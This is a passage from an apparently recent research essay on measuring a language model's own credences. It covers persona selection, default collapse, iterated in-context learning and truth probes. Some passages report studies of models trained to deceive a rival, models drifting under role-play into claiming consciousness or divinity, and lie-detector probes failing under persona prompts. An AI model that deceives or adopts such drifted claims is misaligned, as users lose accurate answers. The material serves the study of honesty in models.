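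Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, once with no added prompt and once after the sentence "You are a helpful assistant," and calculated from its choices how strongly it favoured each task. Across 200 tasks, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.975, so for this model, giving no role had nearly the same effect as asking for the assistant. Credences might behave differently, and a correlation would be a weak test of them, because it would still be 1 if the added sentence raised every credence by 10 percentage points.

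### The assistant as a character the model selects

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, propose the persona selection model to explain how the assistant comes about. To predict stories and forum threads, a base model has to keep track of what the people in them know and want. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a sensible continuation depends on what each of them believes. The base model thus learns to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

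The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats post-training as a process of updating on evidence. The base model starts with a distribution over hypotheses about what the assistant is like, and each training example adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the desired reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful and a careless version of the assistant start at 0.5 each, and that the careful one would give a desired reply with probability 0.9 and the careless one with probability 0.3. After one example the careful version has a weight of

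(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and after two it has 0.90. What remains is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts.

This complicates reading off the assistant's credence. If the careful version would affirm p with probability 0.60 and the careless one with probability 0.95, the model as a whole affirms it with probability 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635, which matches neither version. The mixture may be close enough to one version for practical purposes. But a slight change in the prompt could alter the weights, and so the overall probability, even if each version's view of p stayed the same.

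The theory supports only half of the proposal. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs to the assistant, as readers do with characters in a story, but they say that attributing them to the underlying model may be fraught. They compare the model to an author. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. They suspect that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the underlying model doesn't know the number either. So the assistant's answer sometimes reflects what the underlying model knows, but we may not be able to tell when it does from the answer alone.

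They also consider what might exist besides the assistant, though mostly in terms of goals. On what they call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster, the underlying model is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask. On the operating-system view, it is a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism switches between personas. If the operating-system view is right, there is no agent behind the assistant whose credences might be the real ones. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one, which modestly supports the operating-system view.

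One experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close to measuring a credence outside the assistant's turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. Heads would lead to a probability exercise, and tails to a request for code to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants it systematically favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

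Marks and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the underlying model has acquired the assistant's preferences, or that the assistant's traits influence text it isn't supposed to be writing. Either would make the assistant more than a role confined to its own turn, which supports the proposal. But the base model's 50% is more accurate for a coin flip, and the assistant's influence seems to have made the estimate worse.

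### Whether a chosen default can be the model's own

Developers chose the default assistant and could have chosen another. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show how easily training can change a default. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first. In each run, training consistently favoured one side. They then asked the models new questions without specifying a perspective. With the simplest training method, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all of these questions after seeing a small fraction of the training data once. This happened for both sides of all six value dimensions, even where the model had initially leaned the other way.

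Dierking and colleagues call this concentration "default collapse". The models also became worse at arguing the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Extra training in recognition alone restored much of their ability to argue the other side and left the default mostly intact.

These dilemmas concern cultural values, so no answer was false. Still, the result undermines one reason for giving a model's default answer special weight, its firmness. Opposite training produced equally firm defaults on opposite sides, so firmness is not evidence that an answer reflects anything about the model before training.

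A defender can accept this. People also get many beliefs from parents and teachers, and we usually still count those beliefs as their own. Training changes the weights, so on this view two models with opposite training are two believers. Facts also limit the developer's choice in a way that values don't, because a developer who rewards accuracy can't decide which answer about Fincher will earn the reward. I think this is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, as long as the developer rewarded accuracy.

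### Drift from the default and its origin in the base model

Post-training holds a model only loosely in its default. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Practical and technical requests kept the model near its default, but it moved away when users confided distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

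Drift in itself is not an objection to the normal-conditions argument, just as the red lamp is not. Researchers can use the axis to check whether conditions are normal, and most factual questions resemble the practical requests that keep a model near its default.

Questions about the model itself are harder. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B at first said that it wasn't aware in the way the user was. After the user kept insisting that something more was happening, it told them they were "touching the edges of something real". Like the device on the wire, the questioning changes the conditions under which we wanted the answer. A single question would probably have less effect than a long conversation, but the assistant's default may be least stable on the claims where people most want to know its own view.

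Lu and colleagues can also keep a model's score on the axis from falling below a threshold, by adding just enough of the axis to bring it back up. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-play, without reducing scores on tests of ability. It would be an odd way to measure credence, though, because it alters the model's computation, so any credence measured would be the altered model's.

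The axis also seems to predate the assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models and added it to the activations of base models completing phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. If the assistant is largely adapted from helpful humans in the training text, it can look like one more persona, with no special claim to hold the model's credence.

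Marks and colleagues make a comparison with evolution that suggests a reply. Evolution adapted the same set of forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates, and a bat's wing is for flying even though it developed from something that wasn't. Internal states could likewise have acquired the function of giving true answers when post-training put them to that use, wherever they came from. The evidence from base models is also limited. In Gemma, the main directions of variation were nearly identical before and after post-training, but the base model was processing responses that the post-trained model had written. This suggests that the base model can tell characters apart, but doesn't show whether it favours any of them.

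### When the default answer departs from what the model represents

An assistant can stay in character and still give an answer that misrepresents the information in its weights. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its reply with "No" before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A researcher who read only the first word would have concluded that the model doubted the sum. The defender can treat this as a flaw in the yes-or-no form and ask what 3 + 5 is instead.

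Other cases involve the character itself. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. In their view, the training raised the model's credence that the assistant lives in that century. If so, the training may have changed the model's credence about who is speaking but not about how many states there are, even though its default assistant now gives the wrong number.

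Developers could also produce such a gap on purpose. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case nobody lies, because Bob doesn't know the results. If the default assistant's credence is the model's own, then in that case the model doesn't know them either, although they are in its weights and it would give them when playing Alice.

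The defender can't dismiss Bob's answer as the product of abnormal conditions, since post-training prepared the model for exactly this question. The defender could instead dismiss it using the truth-aim argument, because the developers rewarded a denial instead of an accurate answer. But the default assistant's answers would then express the model's credence only on subjects where training rewarded accuracy, and people outside the company that trained a model rarely know which subjects those are.

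## Procedures meant to cancel the influence of the prompt

If no wording or speaker is clearly the right one, researchers can look for a procedure that gives the same result whatever prompt it starts from, rather than for the best prompt. On this view, context distorts every reply, but the distortions can fade over a long series in which each reply helps determine the next prompt. The result would be a better candidate for the model's own credence than any single answer.

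### Iterated in-context learning

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from psychology, where researchers use it to measure people's priors. A prior is a credence held before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the credence held afterward. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted the procedure to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In their version, the model learns only from the text in its prompt, and its weights stay fixed.

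In one task, the experimenters told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. If it answered 80, their software picked a random age between 1 and 80, asked about a man of that age, and repeated the process with the new answer. After enough rounds, the answers should be distributed like the model's prior about men's lifespans, whatever the initial age was.

The argument that the chain approaches the prior assumes that the model is Bayesian and that each answer is a random draw from its posterior. Suppose a hypothesis comes from the model's prior, and the software generates data from that hypothesis. Each pair of hypothesis and data then occurs with the probability the model assigns to it. If the model draws a new hypothesis from its posterior given those data, the new pairs occur with the same probabilities, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. As long as every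 hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the prior is the only distribution that stays the same from round to round, and the chain approaches it from any start.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model has a prior of 0.7 that a patient is infected and 0.3 that the patient is healthy. A test comes out positive for 80% of infected patients and 40% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the model's posteriors are

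P(infected | positive) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 0.8235

P(infected | negative) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18) = 0.4375.

If the model's last answer was "infected", the software generates a positive test with probability 0.8, and the chance that the model says "infected" again is 0.8 × 0.8235 + 0.2 × 0.4375 = 0.746. If its last answer was "healthy", the chance that it now says "infected" is 0.4 × 0.8235 + 0.6 × 0.4375 = 0.592. The long-run share s of "infected" answers must satisfy

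s = 0.746s + 0.592(1 − s),

which gives s = 0.70, the prior. The approach is quick. A chain that starts at "healthy" has a 59% chance of being at "infected" after one round, 68% after two and almost 70% after three.

### The results for GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds in their main tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its priors are mostly of historical interest, but the experiments show what the method can produce.

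- For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, the most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. The overall distributions sometimes differed, especially for the reigns of pharaohs, where GPT-4's predictions were more appropriate than people's.
- In a coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Most chains ended near 0 or 100, as if it expected coins to be heavily biased. Chains of human answers show a similar pattern.
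- GPT-4 also estimated how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. The prior recovered from the chains predicted GPT-4's other judgements about proteins that switch genes on slightly better than a flat prior did (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was higher (0.79 against 0.72), but the typical error was slightly larger.
- When the experimenters asked directly about the arrival of superhuman AI, GPT-4 mostly apologised or gave broad ranges. The chains gave a median of 2042, along with 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

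The procedure is appealing because it yields a distribution on subjects where the default assistant avoids giving a figure, as the forecasts show. The protein results come closest to testing whether the model uses this distribution as a prior, and they offer only modest support that it does.

### The wording that stays the same

If a different wording of the question about the patient gives the model a prior of 0.5, the chance of answering "infected" becomes 0.583 after "infected" and 0.417 after "healthy", and the chain settles on 0.50 from any start. The procedure has cancelled the influence of the starting answer but not that of the template, the part of the prompt that is the same in every round.

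Zhu and Griffiths's templates for lifespans and the three forecasts included a system prompt describing GPT-4 as an expert at predicting future events. We can't tell from the chains what the medians would have been without that description. A researcher choosing a template faces the same problem as one choosing a canonical question.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, varied part of the template, using a game in which player A sends money, the experimenter triples it, and player B decides how much to return. Twenty models predicted the fraction returned after seeing five earlier exchanges. From nine starting values, the chains of predictions typically converged within 20 rounds. But when the researchers described player A to GPT-4.1 as a particular kind of person or a public figure, the average prediction ranged from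 0.298 to 0.447. Part of this range may be appropriate, because the descriptions changed the subject of the question as well as its wording, and people may well return more money to Malala Yousafzai than to Mark Zuckerberg.

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Models were given a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere. With the same points, they made different predictions when they answered for one location at a time than when they answered for all locations in a single reply, although the reply format gives no information about the curve. A warning that the points didn't determine a unique curve made the one-at-a-time predictions more varied, while an unrelated warning had little effect. Lei and Cooper call such wording an "effective prior", meaning that it systematically shifts predictions when the data stay fixed. Their tasks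 concern numerical curves instead of factual claims, but any such shift would recur in every round of a chain.

The experimenter also chooses how to generate the data. If the software produces positive tests for 40% of healthy patients while the model puts the figure at 20%, the chain in the example settles on 0.74 instead of 0.70. *PriorProbe* (2026) raises this problem for experiments with people, whose expectations about the data may differ from the experimenter's. For many propositions, there is no obvious way to generate data. To run a chain on whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the experimenter would have to invent a source of evidence, such as a witness who is right 80% of the time, and the model would have to treat the witness as that reliable.

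### Models that don't sample from a posterior

The convergence argument also fails if the model's answers aren't random draws. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that the two peaks in the coin task could arise without any prior. Suppose a model scales up the proportion it sees, so that after 3 heads in 10 flips it predicts 30 in 100. The software then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Eventually a batch comes out all heads or all tails, the model predicts 100 or 0, and the chain stays there. The expected proportion of heads stays the same from round to round, so 30% of the chains that start with 3 heads end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

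Cui and Yu propose varying the start to detect this. GPT-4o mini failed the test on coins because its final answers depended on the start much as the scaling rule predicts. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached similar distributions from every start, and the two Claude models' answers centred on one half. Every model passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so either explanation may account for its coin result.

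Passing the test doesn't show that a chain has found a prior. GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only state where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu attribute this to the repeated prompting, which amplified a small quirk until all heads was nearly certain, and not to a belief that coins always land heads. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes a similar effect in the evolution of languages, where repeated learning can turn a weak bias into an almost universal pattern.

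The infection example can fail in the same way. If the model always gives the more probable answer, it outputs "infected" after every positive test and "healthy" after every negative one. The long-run share of "infected" is then two thirds wherever the chain starts. But the share would be the same for any prior between one third and three quarters, so we learn almost nothing about the prior even though the chain is stable.

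Asking for an average instead of a draw distorts the result less. Yan and colleagues treat each prediction in their game as the mean of the model's posterior. If an ideal Bayesian answered this way, its chains would have the right average but too little spread. For a flat prior, the standard deviation would be about 0.22 instead of 0.29.

More recent models are still bad at producing random draws on request. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, it chose one server so rarely that an attacker who targeted it would have succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% under equal choice. When they asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit, it put 66% of its probability on a single digit, whereas its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. If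 a model can describe a distribution correctly and still not sample from it, we need evidence before assuming that its answers follow its posterior, although drawing from its own posterior is a slightly different task from drawing from a stated distribution.

In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) keep a list of true-or-false answers to several claims, repeatedly erase one, and have the model fill it in again given the others. If every answer always has some chance of appearing, this chain of revisions settles into exactly one long-run distribution, even when the model's answers conflict and no single coherent set of credences could produce them all. Choi and colleagues describe this distribution as a compromise. It can be useful. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B judged 74% of claims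 correctly when it revised 64 answers together, compared with 59% when it judged each claim alone. But if the answers conflict, revising them in a fixed order instead of a random one can lead to a different compromise.

### Asking the same question until the answer settles

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a model answer the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times in one context, instead of using generated data. At each step they record the probabilities it assigns to the options. Earlier answers stay in the context, so they can affect later ones.

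They test these probabilities against a coherence condition called the martingale property:

expected probability after k more answers = probability now.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.60. If writing "A" would raise this to 0.64 and writing another letter would lower it to 0.54, the expected probability after one more answer is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.60, and the condition holds. If the expected probability after one more answer were 0.75, the condition would fail, since the model has received no outside information.

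Llama 3.1 8B broke the condition at first, because its average probabilities on a commonsense question drifted over roughly the first five answers before levelling off. Kim and colleagues infer that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access immediately. To reach the stable stage sooner, they ask the question in the ordinary way and place a few of the resulting "seed" answers in the prompt. They also fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities match its later ones, but any credence measured afterwards belongs to a model with different weights.

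The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks makes it hard to accept that the settled answers are the true ones:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the model settled on answers that were much worse than its immediate ones. If it knew the answer and only needed time to reach it, we would expect the settled answers to be better. Seeds restored the accuracy, so the result depended on how the series began. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the settled belief unchanged on average. Their argument would work if the seeds came from the same prompt as the later answers, but they come from the ordinary question, and a 28-point gap on CommonsenseQA suggests that the difference between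 the prompts matters.

The effect on calibration was mixed. With five seeds, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25 to 13 percentage points on TinyMMLU, stayed at 13 on AI2-ARC, and rose from 11 to 20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration.

Kim and colleagues use an elaborate template in which they tell Llama that it is an expert in multiple-choice questions, ask it to assign a probability to each option, and request 100 independent samples. They give OLMo 3 7B different instructions, which call it an expert in generating synthetic data. They list reducing this dependence on the prompt as an open problem, but the martingale property can't solve it. If a model satisfied the property from the start, its expected final probability would equal its initial one, so averaging over many runs would return the number that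 the prompt first produced.

### Averaging over prompts

A simpler proposal is to ask the question in many ways and average the answers. This makes the result less sensitive to any one wording, but an average needs weights, and choosing them raises the same problem as choosing a neutral prompt. If one wording gives 0.71 and another gives 0.60, equal weights yield 0.655. Adding three close paraphrases of the first wording, each of which also gives 0.71, raises the average to 0.688, although nothing about the model has changed. Weighting prompts by how often people use them would avoid this, but it would measure what users typically hear, and the result would change as users' prompts changed. Choi and colleagues can give equal weight to every order in which a list of claims might appear, because a list has a fixed number of orders. There is no fixed set of ways to ask a question, so anyone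 who takes the average as the model's own credence needs a reason to favor one weighting of prompts over others.

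## Reading a credence from internal states

The approaches so far infer a model's credence from the text it produces, so researchers have to choose a prompt. Researchers can instead try to read the credence from the model's activations. They hope that context changes what the model says but not the credence it holds internally. A model playing Aristotle would then say that the Sun orbits the Earth while its activations still represented the claim as false. If researchers could read that representation, they wouldn't need a neutral prompt, since every prompt would give the same reading.

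Reading a credence from internal states assumes a mentalist view of belief. Experiments can provide evidence against this view. If it is right, the internal reading should not change when only the model's role changes.

### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". They feed each one to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the statement's last token. Then they look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Logistic regression instead gives each activation a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted total predicts well which statements are true.

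Suppose, in an invented example with only two activations, that true statements average (4, 2) and false ones (1, 1). The direction is (3, 1). A new statement has activations (2, 2), so its projection is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The same sum gives 14 for the average true statement and 4 for the average false one. If we rescale so that the false average is 0 and the true average is 1, the new statement lands at

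(8 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 0.40.

This value is only a position between two averages, not a 40% confidence. Another statement could land at 1.3 or −0.2, whereas a credence must lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression outputs a probability, but how close that probability is to 0 or 1 depends partly on a penalty the researchers set for large weights. If a stronger penalty halved every weight, an output of 0.88 would become 0.73 even though the language model had not changed.

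Researchers mostly judge probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every true statement 0.51 and every false one 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, as would a probe that gave them 0.99 and 0.01. A probe with a perfect AUROC may therefore show which of two claims the model favours without showing its credence in either.

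Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods that Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, replaces labels with coherence. It looks for a direction on which a statement's score p and its negation's score n make this penalty small:

(1 − p − n)² + (the smaller of p and n)².

The first term is the negation test from the discussion of assent ratios. The second stops a probe from passing by always giving 0.5, but it also pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. For "this coin will land heads" and its negation, the sensible scores of 0.5 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 get 0.01. Coherence also doesn't single out the model's own belief. As Schouten and colleagues note, critics have pointed out that such a probe might find how commonly people hold a belief, or what a person in the text would think.

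### Role-play that leaves the reading in place

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when a different name appeared. In one task, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 31 + 45 = 86. The researchers trained probes only on the prompts without "Bob" and applied them to the prompts with "Bob". In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

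Mallen and colleagues call this "context-independent knowledge", which is close to what the view requires. But these models had learned in training a narrow behavior tied to a keyword. Role-play is more demanding because the model must take on a character's whole outlook.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied such outlooks with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 "era-believed" falsehoods that the persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 topic-matched falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a difference between them should come from the persona.

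Sturgeon and colleagues found that a system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B take on the persona's identity in every test reply, but caused little change in how the model represented truth. They then tried two deeper interventions. Persona fine-tuning used 300 in-character answers. Character training taught the model a written account of the persona's voice and worldview, then had it learn from self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they also tested a model trained on bad medical advice. Training of this kind makes models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. The table below shows how the falsehoods moved on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one). The other columns show how often the model stood by a false claim after the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and how often it later reasoned from the claim.

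| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01 in the same model, so the training didn't simply blur true and false. The middle figure isn't quite comparable with the other two, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere give 0.124 as the gap that opened between era-believed and matched falsehoods at layer 30, but 0.201 at layer 56, where they measured the misaligned model. Layer 30 is also a doubtful choice because the probe was trained on text without a chat template, and a check showed that at layers 24 to 30 it couldn't separate true statements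 from false ones once the template was present. At layer 56 it could, with an AUROC of 0.92.

These results support the view that a model can speak as Darwin without adopting his beliefs. The behaviour of the model with persona fine-tuning also fits this view, since it mostly gave way when challenged, often without leaving character. The misaligned model is harder to interpret because it also stood by harmless falsehoods, so its high rate may partly reflect a general resistance to challenge. However, the scores work poorly as credences. Era-believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, so they must have started near 0.38. Few people would conclude that Llama was 38% confident in the aether and similar discarded theories before anyone asked it to play a role.

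Falsehoods believed in the persona's era lost less of their score than the matched falsehoods under every method, and with system prompts this held for all 15 personas. At layer 30, a system prompt lowered the raw scores of era-believed falsehoods by 0.91 and of matched ones by 1.88, but it lowered the scores of simple truths that hold in any era by 2.38. If these scores directly measured confidence, playing Darwin would lower the model's confidence in plain facts more than in either group of falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute shifts in the overall level to the chat formatting, so they report contrasts with a neutral baseline instead of the scores themselves.

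Some of the trace came from text that had nothing to do with the persona. When the experimenters put 32 biographical facts about the persona in the context instead of a system prompt, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88. Facts about other people gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica still gave 0.33. (In Qwen 3 8B, only the persona's own biography produced a positive gap.)

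### Conversations that reverse the reading

Earlier work had also found that irrelevant text changes probe scores. Schouten and colleagues trained probes on statements that stood alone, then put a premise before each statement. For example, the premise that December is in winter in New York preceded the statement that the shortest period of daylight there comes in June. Relevant premises had roughly the effect they should. For Llama 2 7B, one probe's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for supported statements and fell to 0.24 for contradicted ones. But an unrelated premise typically moved the score 0.90 times as much as a relevant one, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as much. Training the probe on statements with premises cut these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52. The models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a score that changes as much with random characters as with relevant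 evidence is not measuring belief alone.

A more direct challenge comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure adds up, over all the questions,

probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer.

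A negative total means that the probe scores false answers above true ones. After the "opposite day" prompt, the total was negative even for basic science questions, which suggested that the probe was tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore retrained the probe on examples from both the empty context and opposite day, labelled in both cases by what is actually true.

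The improved probe still reversed during role-play. The experimenters replayed two written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The total stayed roughly the same for generic questions but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic.

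Gemma's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on generic questions held up after both conversations, but it got every chakra question wrong after the chakra conversation, and its accuracy on consciousness questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after the other conversation. The effect extended a little beyond the topic. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?" fell from 90.0% to 63.3%.

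The reversals depended on the role the model seemed to be playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading alternated with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that became conscious. A final turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid much, but not all, of the change on chakras. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker effects and the 4B version hardly any, perhaps because small models make less use of long contexts.

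### Whether the two results conflict

One study finds that representations of truth barely move under role-play and the other finds that they reverse, but the two studied different claims. The aether belongs with the generic facts, which mostly held in both studies. The reversals concerned chakras and machine consciousness, where Gemma made more mistakes to begin with. The same small shift can reverse a weakly held claim but not a firmly held one. Suppose that role-play adds 0.3 to the score of the false answer the character would give. If the true answer starts at 0.9 and the false one at 0.1, the false one rises to 0.4 and still scores lower. If they start at 0.55 and 0.45, the false one rises to 0.75 and scores higher.

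The contexts also differed. Darwin's system prompt described his era, style and limits of knowledge but didn't state that there is an aether, whereas the chakra conversation contained many turns in which the model had apparently made the claims at issue. Schouten and colleagues found signs that post-training makes a model more inclined to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment, which would help explain the reversal. The two studies also took readings in different places. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, where a model playing Darwin need not treat them as Darwin's words, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer. This difference probably matters less, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn.

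The findings are therefore compatible. They even agree in direction, because falsehoods that people of the era believed also gained relative to their matched controls. A decisive comparison would test the same claims with the same probe, once after a persona prompt and once after a long conversation in character.

The researchers' conclusions are harder to reconcile. Sturgeon and colleagues treat a stable reading as evidence that role-play is shallow. Lampinen and colleagues see the reading reverse, and they too suggest that the model is role-playing, not that its knowledge or beliefs have changed. Both may be right about their own cases. But anyone who says that Gemma's belief about chakras survived the reversal must have inferred that belief from something other than the probe, most likely from what Gemma says in an empty context.

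### The context built into a probe

Every probe learns from examples, and the examples have contexts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why a neutral one can't settle what a probe measures. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe that learns from these trials alone could be tracking either, and no amount of ally data will tell them apart. On rival trials they are opposites, so

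AUROC as a detector of the expected answer = 1 − AUROC as a detector of truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived the rival every time. The probe from ally trials then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. That looks like a model that has hidden the truth or lost it. Yet a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there to read. (It had about twice as many examples, and the bit was stated in the prompt, so it may have been reading a copy of the input.)

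A plain factual question to the default assistant is like an ally trial, because the true answer is also the one the assistant is supposed to give. To learn whether a probe tracks the truth or the expected answer, researchers have to choose contexts where the two differ, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day. A probe that passes one such test may still fail another, as the chakra conversation showed.

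The measured size of an effect can also depend on which model is used to train and calibrate the probe. For Llama after character training, Sturgeon and colleagues found a gap between era-believed and matched falsehoods of 0.201 with a new probe trained on the altered model, and 0.04 with the original model's probe. When they kept the original probe's direction but reset 0 and 1 to the altered model's averages, the gap was 0.39. All three figures come from the same layer and the same 15 personas, and all are positive, so the sign of the effect seems secure.

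Reading a credence from internal states also requires choosing a layer and a baseline. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the direction from false to true with and without added text. The two directions were almost unrelated in early layers and came closest in the middle ones, but never coincided. The study uses the direction without added text as its baseline, but the comparison would give the same result with either direction as the baseline. The choice of layer matters even without added text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separated simple statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but got negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10.

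### Probes that hold across personas

The best evidence for a stable reading comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues' *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas who deny the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The models produced these falsehoods themselves, unlike those in the historical study. The experimenters then placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart just by recognising the prompt.

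Many earlier probes failed. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Further tests suggested that such probes were tracking things that usually accompany truth. In one test, the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to select either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. Almost all the earlier probes tended to select "[11]".

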